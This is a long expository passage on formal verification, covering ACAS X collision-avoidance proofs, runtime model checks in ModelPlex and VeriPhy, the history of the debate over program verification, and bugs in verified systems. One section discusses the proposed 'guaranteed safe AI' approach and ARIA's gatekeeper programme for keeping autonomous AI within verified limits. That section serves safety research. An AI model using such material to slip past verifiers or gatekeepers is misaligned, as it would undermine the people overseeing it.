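A measured number also doesn't show how the error depends on the conditions. In the tracking example, the formula $|v|/5$ gives an error of 20 cm when the point's speed doubles to 1 m/s. Someone who had only measured the 10 cm error at 0.5 m/s would have to repeat the tests at the new speed.

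Even a change to the robot's own software can mean that earlier error measurements no longer apply. *Model-Based Geometry-Aware Generative Optimization for Constrained Locomotion Planning* (2026) describes a walking-robot planner that its developers calibrated in simulation before adding the final stages that adjust its commands. The paper states that the calibration therefore doesn't measure the complete system's error, and that the demonstrations on real robots "do not establish a uniform hardware tracking-error bound".

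Learning adds a further difficulty, because a robot that improves its plans also changes which situations it meets. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that learns a world model, which predicts the results of the robot's actions. Most of its data come from the main corridor. The robot then finds a rarely used shortcut, and the model predicts that it is fast and safe because the data contain no forklifts there. A small average error in the corridor is no reason to trust this prediction. Planning can make this worse, since a search for the best route will favour places where the model overestimates speed or safety.

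According to Delgrange, current estimates of a learned model's error often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the robot has explored every state. He proposes updating the estimate during operation and treating the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data about it. This proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested. Counting visits could show that the shortcut is poorly explored, but not that forklifts have started using the main corridor since the robot collected its data.

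## Aircraft collision avoidance: a small flight model checked against a large decision table

The robot planners used a simple model from the start, so their designers could allow for the tracking error in every plan. ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners, gets its decisions from a huge table computed by optimisation. Researchers wrote a small model of two aircraft in flight, proved which advice is safe in it, and compared the results with the table.

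The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, a system from the 1970s. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It can give a pilot 16 different advisories, all about vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

To build the table, the designers divided possible encounters into a grid and gave each outcome a value. A near collision has a large negative value. An advisory has a small negative one, because needless alerts distract pilots. An algorithm then calculated the expected value of each advisory over the ways the encounter might continue. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points and, with some extra rules, picks the advisory with the highest score. The grid for version 13 has more than 648 billion points,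 far too many for anyone to read, and a high average score doesn't show that an advisory prevents every collision. (The ACAS Xu networks discussed earlier are compressed versions of a similar table.)

### A safe region for one advisory

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, left the table out of their model. The model's controller may issue any advisory that passes a test $L$, which depends on the current positions and speeds. In outline, their theorem is

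$$\text{init}\land L\;\Rightarrow\;[((\text{advise};\,?L)\cup\text{skip};\ \text{accelerate};\ \text{move})^*]\ \text{no near collision}.$$

This is a formula of differential dynamic logic, which describes systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The square brackets mean that the conclusion holds after every run, and the star means that the steps inside can repeat any number of times. The test $?L$ discards any run in which a new advisory fails $L$, while "skip" keeps the old advisory. The pilot may choose any acceleration that obeys the advisory, and "move" stands for differential equations that describe the aircraft's motion over any length of time.

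If every advisory in the table passed $L$, the table would refine the model's controller at the grid points. Checking this takes one calculation per point, without following any encounter to its end.

To see what $L$ looks like, suppose that two aircraft fly head-on, the intruder stays level, and the pilot of the other aircraft obeys an instruction to climb at once. Let $r$ be the horizontal distance between them, $c$ their closing speed, and $h$ the intruder's height relative to the pilot's aircraft. The pilot's climb rate is $v$, the advisory demands at least $u\ge v$, and the pilot accelerates upwards at $a$ or more until reaching it. After $t$ seconds the aircraft has then climbed at least

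$$y(t)=\begin{cases}vt+\tfrac12at^2 & \text{if } t<(u-v)/a,\\[2pt] ut-\dfrac{(u-v)^2}{2a} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The advisory is safe if

$$\forall t\ge 0:\quad |r-ct|>500\ \ \text{or}\ \ h<y(t)-100.$$

At every moment, the intruder must be either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the lowest height the pilot's aircraft could have.

Two level aircraft at the same altitude are closing at 800 feet per second when one is advised to climb at 25 feet per second (1,500 per minute). ACAS X's designers assume it accelerates upward by at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. After the first three seconds, its climb in feet is $y(t)=25t-39$, which passes 100 feet at 5.56 seconds. The aircraft close 4,450 feet in that time, so the advisory is safe if they start more than 4,950 feet apart, which leaves more than 500 feet between them horizontally.

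Pilots need time to react, and ACAS X's designers allow five seconds for this advisory. The distance depends heavily on what the pilot can do in the model during those five seconds.

| During the first five seconds | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| The pilot is already responding | 4,950 feet |
| The aircraft stays level | 8,950 feet |
| The aircraft may accelerate downwards at half of gravity | 36,150 feet |

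In the last row, the aircraft could be 200 feet lower and descending at 80 feet per second after five seconds, and would then take another 40 seconds to recover. Jeannin and colleagues included this worst case in their checks but acknowledge that it may be unrealistic.

A condition about every future moment is awkward to evaluate billions of times, so the researchers derived an equivalent formula that doesn't mention $t$ and proved the equivalence in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Proving safety directly from the second formula had been much harder. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to this example and treats replacing one formula with the other as a refinement between two versions of the model, so the safety theorem carries over without a new proof about flight.

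### Where the table and the proof disagreed

Jeannin and colleagues counted a grid point as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and some other advisory passed it. The comparison ran for about eight days on 480 processor cores. They repeated it for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration limits, so the results below are ranges.

| | Advisory is safe if followed forever | Advisory is safe or still correctable |
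|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | About 196 billion | 648 billion |
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion (about 8%) | 32 to 899 million (0.005 to 0.14%) |
| Points where no advisory passes | 10.4 to 13.5 billion (5 to 7%) | 11.0 to 14.2 billion (about 2%) |

The first column covers only points where no advisory is yet in force. Its percentages are rough because the figure of 196 billion is hard to reconcile with the published grid. Only one of the grid's 33 settings for the previous advisory is "none", which suggests about 20 billion such points (648 billion divided by 33).

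The designers regarded many of the first counterexamples as false alarms. Early in an encounter, ACAS X often gives a mild advisory, or none, and strengthens it later if the danger remains. When the team tried some of these cases on the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them with a later, stronger advisory.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore added the test in the second column. It follows the first advisory for a few seconds and finds the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could reach. The advisory passes if the strongest climb from the lowest position, or the strongest descent from the highest, would still avoid the intruder. A failure suggests that the table's advisory led to a point where no later advisory could ensure safety, even though a safe choice had been available.

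Even these counterexamples can be spurious, because the tests are sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, the second test in effect fixes the later advisory at the start, whereas ACAS X can wait to see how the aircraft has moved before choosing it. A longer pilot delay can also lower the counts misleadingly, because it leaves more points where no advisory passes the tests, and those points don't count as counterexamples.

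In the most serious disagreements, the advice seemed to cause a near collision. In one case, the aircraft start 4,000 feet apart and close at 200 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second, and the intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second. They come within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds. If neither changes course, the pilot's aircraft will be 415 feet above the intruder by then. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off, the aircraft gains only about 68 feet, and the intruder ends up 94 feet above it.

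In other cases the advisory seemed to have no benefit, because the climb rates it ruled out would have avoided the intruder and some of those it allowed would not. The designers accepted a further group of cases in exchange for fewer alerts. Some of these also looked worse in the model than in practice, since real aircraft often level off instead of continuing a steep climb or descent.

The ACAS X team had already found the "do not climb" fault through simulation and was correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues turned other counterexamples into test encounters and shared a set with the designers for tuning the system. *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* describes the work as an integral part of development. It is still unclear how much the proofs changed the final table, since the only correction Jeannin and colleagues report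 is for the "do not climb" fault. In *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues present a verified test that they used to independently evaluate the final version, Run 15.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison covers the grid points, but in flight ACAS X mostly uses values interpolated between them.

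### What the flight model assumes

The theorem holds if the pilot responds within the assumed delay and with at least the assumed acceleration. The comparison with the table also assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is stronger. If the intruder in the example of the two level aircraft also starts climbing at 25 feet per second, with the same acceleration, the vertical distance between them stays at zero. They collide even though the pilot obeyed the advisory.

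Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. In some versions the intruder can change its vertical speed, and in one it can turn. They proved conditions under which the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. Those limits must be tight enough for the first aircraft to counter the intruder's moves, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Proving that a safe manoeuvre exists is also weaker than proving that every response obeying the advisory is safe.

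### Checking the model while the system runs

No proof can establish these assumptions, but an onboard computer can check whether the motion it observes is consistent with them. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the verified model. For the water tank, such a check would compare successive gauge readings and flag 49 followed by 55, because the model contains no such step.

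Let $x$ be one observed state and $x^+$ the next. ModelPlex checks whether some run of the model leads from $x$ to $x^+$. KeYmaera X uses a proof to turn this condition into an arithmetic formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this with Simplex, an older method for guarding an untrusted controller. ModelPlex's checks come with a correctness proof and also cover the motion of the system.

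Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, give the example of a robot in a corridor. It is a distance $d$ from an obstacle, has top speed $V$, and makes a new decision at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may choose any speed up to $V$ if $d\ge\varepsilon V$, since it can't reach the obstacle before the next decision. Otherwise it must stop. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the proof gives two checks:

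| Check | Formula | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new speed $v^+$ allowed? | $(d\ge\varepsilon V\land 0\le v^+\le V)\lor v^+=0$ | Stop instead, which is provably safe |
| After time $t$, is the new distance $d^+$ acceptable? | $0\le t\le\varepsilon\ \land\ d^+\ge v(\varepsilon-t)$ | Raise an alarm and do whatever seems best |

With $V=25$ cm/s and $\varepsilon=0.22$ s, the robot must be at least 5.5 cm from the obstacle to keep driving. Suppose it is 6 cm away and drives at full speed for 0.2 seconds. The model predicts a distance of 1 cm, and the second check requires at least 0.5 cm. A measured distance of 0.3 cm would fail, perhaps because the obstacle had moved.

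The second check allows small differences from the predicted path because real sensor readings never match it exactly, but it can also miss large ones. For example, it would still pass if an obstacle jumped from 75 cm away to 30 cm in one cycle, even though obstacles in the model never move. The check detects a mismatch only once the distance is too short for the safety argument to hold, which may leave little time to react.

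### From the check to machine code

VeriPhy builds a program around these checks. Any controller, however unreliable, can propose a speed, and the program replaces the proposal if it fails the first check. To allow for rounding, VeriPhy keeps an interval for each value. If the interval for the robot's distance is 54 to 56 mm and the limit is 55 mm, the result of the check is "unknown", and the program stops the robot. The verified compiler CakeML translates the program into machine code.

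The resulting theorem is that the robot stays safe as long as the program reports no violation of the model and the sensors and actuators work as specified. The proof uses three theorem provers, and Bohrer and colleagues translated some definitions between two of them by hand. Users have to trust that translation, an arithmetic solver, and the separation in memory between the program and the untrusted controller. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, follow-up work uses a theory of games to support more kinds of model.

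Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a small wheeled robot that started 75 cm from an obstacle. When a deliberately faulty controller accelerated near the obstacle, the program overrode it at about 4.6 cm, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away.

The robot's laser sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, and its distance readings could be wrong by up to 3 cm. A safety margin of about 3 cm allowed for the measurement error, but it doesn't help when the sensor misses an obstacle. The program then receives the same readings as in an empty corridor, so both checks pass. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state, but no check on the readings can catch a false reading that fits the model.

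Detection may also come too late. When the water tank's gauge goes from 49 to 55, the level has already reached the forbidden zone. The robot can at least stop, though that may not help if an obstacle is moving towards it. An airliner can't stop in the air, and at more than 10 billion grid points in the comparison with ACAS X, no advisory passed the test. If an intruder turned unexpectedly and brought the aircraft to one of those points, an on-board check could detect that the straight-flight assumption had failed, but there would be no provably safe advisory to give the pilot.

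## World models proposed for AI safety guarantees

Researchers could write the flight model for ACAS X by hand because it described only two aircraft. An AI system that designs molecules or manages a power grid affects far more of the world. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending such proofs to these AI systems, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI".

Their guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. In symbols, the system is a tuple

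$$\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi\rangle,$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $m$ is the world model. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that number. The AI passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen or a poison, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. Without a world model, a proof could show only that certain inputs lead to the answer "reject", not that the accepted sequences are harmless.

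The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand how the AI produced it or prove something about every possible behaviour of a huge neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be easier to understand than a policy, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. The analogy is limited because people invented the rules of chess and know all of them, which isn't true of the rules that govern the real world.

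### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models in levels by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Two of the levels include probabilistic causal models, which give the probabilities of different outcomes and show how an intervention would change them.

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Nothing explicit |
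| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models | The whole model, which human experts audit |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The proof that links each model to physics |
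| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof, which needs no facts about the world |

Level 5 suits properties such as "this program never writes outside its buffer, whatever data arrives". It can't cover most physical harm, because almost any action would hurt someone in some imaginable world. One system can combine levels, for example by using level 5 for its sensors and a weaker model for its interactions with people.

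Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build world models of complex surroundings. A language model could write the world model as a program that people can read, or a learning system could keep many theories and weight each by how well it fits the data. The second approach should make the system less confident in unfamiliar situations, where the theories disagree. Calculating the weights exactly is usually infeasible, so the system would have to approximate them.

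They place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems too high, because level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from physical laws, and the handwritten models in the earlier cases had no such proof. For example, the engineers on New York's Flushing line assumed a minimum braking force instead of deriving it from the physics of brakes.

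### What level 4 would have to prove

Although physics is unfinished, Dalrymple and colleagues consider its best theories completely accurate in some domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, seems irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification could also require the system to stay within domains where the theories are known to hold. A single proof linking particle physics to power grids would be enormous, so they suggest building models in stages, the way science treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

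Everyday physical rules are not strictly sound abstractions of particle motion. Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in either half. The probability that all of them are in the left half is $2^{-100}$, or about 1 in $10^{30}$. A model in which gas always spreads out would rule out this case, although the detailed model allows it. A sound model has to include the case, preferably with its probability, because without it a proof would have to give the case the same weight as a likely event.

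The formal definition therefore includes probabilities:

$$f:X\to\Delta X,\qquad a:X\to\mathcal P A,\qquad g:A\to\Delta A,\qquad f\circ a\preceq a\circ g.$$

Here $X$ is the set of detailed states and $A$ is the set of simple ones. $\Delta X$ contains the probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal P A$ contains the sets of simple states. As with the water tank, every result of stepping and then abstracting must also be a result of abstracting and then stepping.

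The functions can't be composed as written. $f$ gives a distribution over next detailed states, but $a$ accepts only a single state. We can lift $a$ by applying it to each possible state and keeping the probabilities, which gives a distribution over sets of simple states. If we apply $a$ first, it gives a set of simple states, but $g$ accepts only one. We can lift $g$ by applying it to every member of the set, which gives a set of distributions.

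The two sides are still different kinds of object. One natural way to compare them is to pick a simple state, possibly at random, from each set on the left. Each way of picking gives a distribution over simple states, and the condition then requires the right side to contain all of these distributions.

Suppose that below level 50 the water in the tank rises by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each with probability 1/5. The tank then reaches the band Middle with probability 1/5 from level 45 and 3/5 from level 47. Both levels belong to Low, but $g$ can give only one distribution for Low, so it can't match both. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a world model allows a set of distributions at each step. Low can then lead to Middle with any probability from 0 to 1, and to High with probability 0. This set covers every level in Low, and the proof that the tank never reaches 55 still works.

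Without probabilities, the condition is the step rule of a backward simulation, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention "reverse simulation" as another name for it. A safety proof also requires the relation to link every detailed state to at least one simple state, since an empty relation would satisfy the condition and prove nothing. The starting states must match too, as in any simulation.

### Starting conditions and people

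The laws of physics describe how the world's state can change, but not what that state is now. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on what human cells are like. Scientists can't deduce this from physics alone and have to infer it from observations, so any mistake they make carries over into the safety proof.

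People are also difficult to model, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an artificial general intelligence and might be impossible to interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism instead. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks them all. The ACAS X proofs treated pilots this way, and allowing for a pilot's worst response roughly quadrupled the safe distance.

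The set of behaviours has to exclude some possibilities, because no self-driving system can guarantee that it will avoid a collision if other drivers may swerve into the car at any moment. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. A collision that would have happened anyway then doesn't count against the AI. But someone who misuses an AI's advice might have done no harm without it, so the modeller still has to decide which misuses to include.

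Combining people's choices with chance also makes the order of events important. A person trying to match the result of a coin toss succeeds half the time if they choose before the toss, but can always succeed if they see the coin first. A model that gets this order wrong could badly underestimate what an attacker can do. Dalrymple listed a single framework for probability and nondeterminism among the programme's open questions. Participants at its first workshop pointed out that the order of operations can affect the result in existing frameworks, which makes it awkward to write models as programs.

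### The cost of a small error at each step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is about 0.37, so at one step per second the guarantee falls to 37% in less than 17 minutes. Keeping it at 99% for a year would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $3\times10^{-10}$.

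The formula is pessimistic because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. But it holds only if $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened so far. If $\varepsilon$ limits only the overall chance at each step, the errors might all fall in different runs. One run in a thousand could go wrong at the first step, another at the second, and so on, until every run contained an error by step 1,000. The guaranteed probability would then be 0 instead of 0.37.

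Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Splitting 1,000 steps into ten periods of 100 raises the guarantee for each period to about 0.90, but the guarantee for all ten is still 0.37. The pauses improve the overall guarantee only if engineers use them to learn something, such as where the model has begun to fail.

The proof doesn't supply $\varepsilon$. Past data may not supply it either, because a new policy can lead the AI into situations the data don't cover, like the warehouse robot's shortcut.

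### Whether the models can exist

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, a 30-day forecast needs starting measurements about a billion times more precise than the forecast itself. A sound model can always allow for the uncertainty by including more possible states, but eventually those states include a disaster, and the verifier has to reject actions that may be safe.

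The chemistry of a cell follows known physical laws, but deriving a drug's effects on a patient from those laws is far beyond present methods. Researchers rely on experiments and statistics instead, so they have no usable detailed model against which to prove a simpler one sound. Nobody has even a candidate for the basic laws of societies.

The proofs would also be very hard to produce. Proving seL4 correct took far more work than writing the kernel, even though the lowest-level model in the proof described only a processor, which is far simpler than the processor's physics. Dalrymple and colleagues name "immense computational complexity" as a main challenge for level 4.

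Later assessments have also been cautious. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants. It states that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct" and that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave. This is not only the view of opponents, since Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the original proposal, served on the planning committee. The report still recommends the research.

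Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This avoids overstating what has been proved, but the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

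Their most general reply is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects world models merely because they involve assumptions, since someone who relies on testing also assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. But the reply doesn't show that a model of society would be accurate enough to support a useful proof.

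The reply about proof effort has become stronger since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do much of the work, with a small checker to catch its mistakes. AI tools have since helped write the refinement proof for Keel, the checker for the Linux kernel. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect each system to take less work once people can reuse specifications and tools. Better provers would make it easier to work out what a model implies, but they can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without data.

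### ARIA's programme

Dalrymple was able to try the idea as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body. His plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that would let an autonomous system act only within agreed limits. The programme would develop modelling languages and proof tools, train AI to use them, and demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. It aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4.

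Under the plan, an early application had to be one that scientists already understood and could measure, and whose outcome was not "swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". Adopting these criteria meant accepting much of the objection about complexity, at least for a first demonstration. Yet the areas under consideration included epidemics and climate, which meet the criteria poorly.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so general models would probably soon have many of the abilities that a specialised team was supposed to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main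 application.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now puts more emphasis on making society resilient. Cybersecurity also suits formal proof better than medicine or economics does. A proof about a firewall can cover any message an attacker might send, without a theory of why the attacker would send it.

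The ambition is still for the tools to eventually handle continuous, random and nondeterministic systems in one framework. But for subjects such as climate and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". This is a much weaker goal than level 4, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the climate.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people examine both, for example by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. Someone who receives a proof also needs evidence that it concerns the system they are about to use.

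The programme has mostly funded theory and tools so far. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded projects lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a definition of the modelling and proof languages about as long as a dissertation. The main *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The team is still working with companies to build and test AI systems based on this research. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

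None of these accounts describes a world model verified down to physical laws or an AI system in use with the full guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

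## Does a chain of proofs only move trust to the lowest model?

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions once AI does most of the proving. A sceptic could go further and argue that proofs never reduce the need for trust at all:

1. A proof relates one formal object to another.
2. The lowest model is a formal object, not the real system.
3. So no chain of proofs reaches the real system.
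4. So a chain of proofs leaves as much to trust as there was before.

The third statement follows from the first two, but the fourth depends on the further assumption that the lowest model is as hard to trust as the whole system was. Critics of program verification argued for the first three in the 1980s, and part of the dispute that followed was about whether those critics also meant the fourth.

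### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, mistakenly reported a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses this false alarm to separate two relationships. A proof can establish the relationship between a program and a model of the world, but Smith knew of no theory that covers the relationship between the model and the world. The designers hadn't predicted the reflections, so a proof that the program met its specification would probably not have exposed the problem. A simulation wouldn't have helped either, because it also depends on a model.

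The specification can also fail to capture what people want. Suppose a program has to factor a number $C$, and its specification requires numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A\times B=C$. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14. If the specification then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Both answers are provably correct, though neither is what people wanted. Smith would therefore replace "correctness" with "relative consistency", meaning that two formal descriptions agree.

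He still saw some value in such proofs, because attempting one forces people to state their model, which exposes many simple bugs. But he thought trust in a program comes mainly from its working reliably in real use, with a proof as extra insurance. So missile defence worried him, because nobody could ever test it under real conditions.

### The quarrel over Fetzer's article

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, instead argued that proofs apply to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which have physical effects when they run. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

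Ten researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a parody in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees and had often written about the limits of proof. They also took him to mean that verification was useless, which he denied in his reply. He was arguing against the belief that a proof can guarantee performance, which he attributed to Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field. He accepted that people can verify physical systems in a weaker sense that relies on experience and is never conclusive.

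In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gives a short refutation of the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, one step of logic proves that any program meets it. This refutes the literal claim, but a specification that every program meets is useless. Once a specification rules something out, whether the running machine meets it depends on facts about the machine.

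Part of the disagreement was about words. Hähnle's *Program and Code* uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what creates signals in a computer. With that distinction, the two sides held similar views on what a proof can do. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column, which egdaylight quotes in a blog post, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". This is very close to Smith's view.

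### What the VIPER proofs covered

In 1989, both sides cited Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher. The ten recommended her report *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988), and Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989), although she had rejected his analysis. That paper explains what she and others had proved about the VIPER microprocessor.

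Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed the VIPER chip for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. The chip has few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stops if it detects an internal error. This simplicity made proofs feasible. The designers described the chip at several levels of detail.

| Level | What it describes | What Cohn reported |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The effect of each instruction on memory and the visible registers | The reference for the proofs |
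| Major state | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Proved to agree with the top level |
| Block model | The instruction decoder, arithmetic unit, memory and signals between them | Effects of each instruction derived, but not compared with the top level |
| Gates | The logic circuit | Checked by a simulation method, with no formal proof |

The one completed comparison was weaker than it sounds. Both upper levels use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof didn't depend on what that unit does and would have succeeded even if the expression added numbers wrongly. The top level also omits what happens when an operator resets the chip or memory fails to respond in time, so no proof against that level could show that VIPER handles these events properly.

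The designers supplied part of the block model as a diagram, which Cohn had to translate into logic. In her first attempt, she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and noticed the mistake only late in the proof, while looking through the model unsystematically.

The work also exposed minor errors in the two upper models, but the chips didn't seem to have them. The manufacturer was already producing chips when Cambridge began work on the major-state model, and apparently used different design documents, so the proofs were only loosely connected to the chips.

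Promotional material nevertheless claimed that VIPER had "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another advertisement claimed a proof for the gate-level design, but Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level. She warned that such claims could be catastrophic if people took them to mean the design could not fail. In her view, nobody should call a system "verified" without stating which levels and operating conditions the proof covers.

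Cohn came closer than Smith or Fetzer to saying that nothing had been gained. She guessed that a chip verified only at an abstract level, under ideal conditions, was not yet significantly safer than any other. But her reasons were that the proof left out levels and that the links between designers, verifiers and manufacturers were weak, and both can improve. She hoped for a proof running from software down to gates, and CakeML's proofs about a compiler and a small processor have since covered much of that range.

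### What changes when a proof succeeds

An unverified program needs a working processor too, so much of what users of a verified program have to trust isn't new. Suppose a system can fail because its requirement is wrong, because its code breaks the requirement, or because the machine misbehaves. The probability of failure is then at most

$$p_{\text{requirement}}+p_{\text{code}}+p_{\text{machine}}.$$

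With a proof that connects the requirement to a model of the machine, it is at most

$$p_{\text{requirement}}+p_{\text{proof}}+p_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{proof}}$ is the probability of a harmful fault in the proof checker or in an unproved link, and $p_{\text{model}}$ is the probability that the machine does something harmful that the lowest model rules out, because the machine breaks down or the model is wrong.

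If the proofs only moved trust, the two sums would be equal, and there is no reason they should be. The proof about seL4's C code exposed 144 defects, which suggests that $p_{\text{code}}$ can be large even when the programmers are careful. But the gain lasts only as long as the proof is updated to match the code. Donaldson cites the seL4 team as having needed about a person-year to re-verify the kernel after adding one feature.

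The parts that remain can also be easier to check than the parts removed. Keel's users, for example, no longer have to trust a huge solver. Many projects can share one model of a processor, so an error that one project finds can be corrected for all. Checks like ModelPlex's can test a model while the system runs. A proof can also guide testing, because testers can try to break its specific assumptions about the unproved parts.

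### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the best evidence on where such assumptions fail. It covers IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers read the code and tested it with faulty networks and disks. Most of the 16 bugs they found were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

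| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim layer | Distributed protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

One of Verdi's bugs could destroy data. The server saved a snapshot of its state after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its code used UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.

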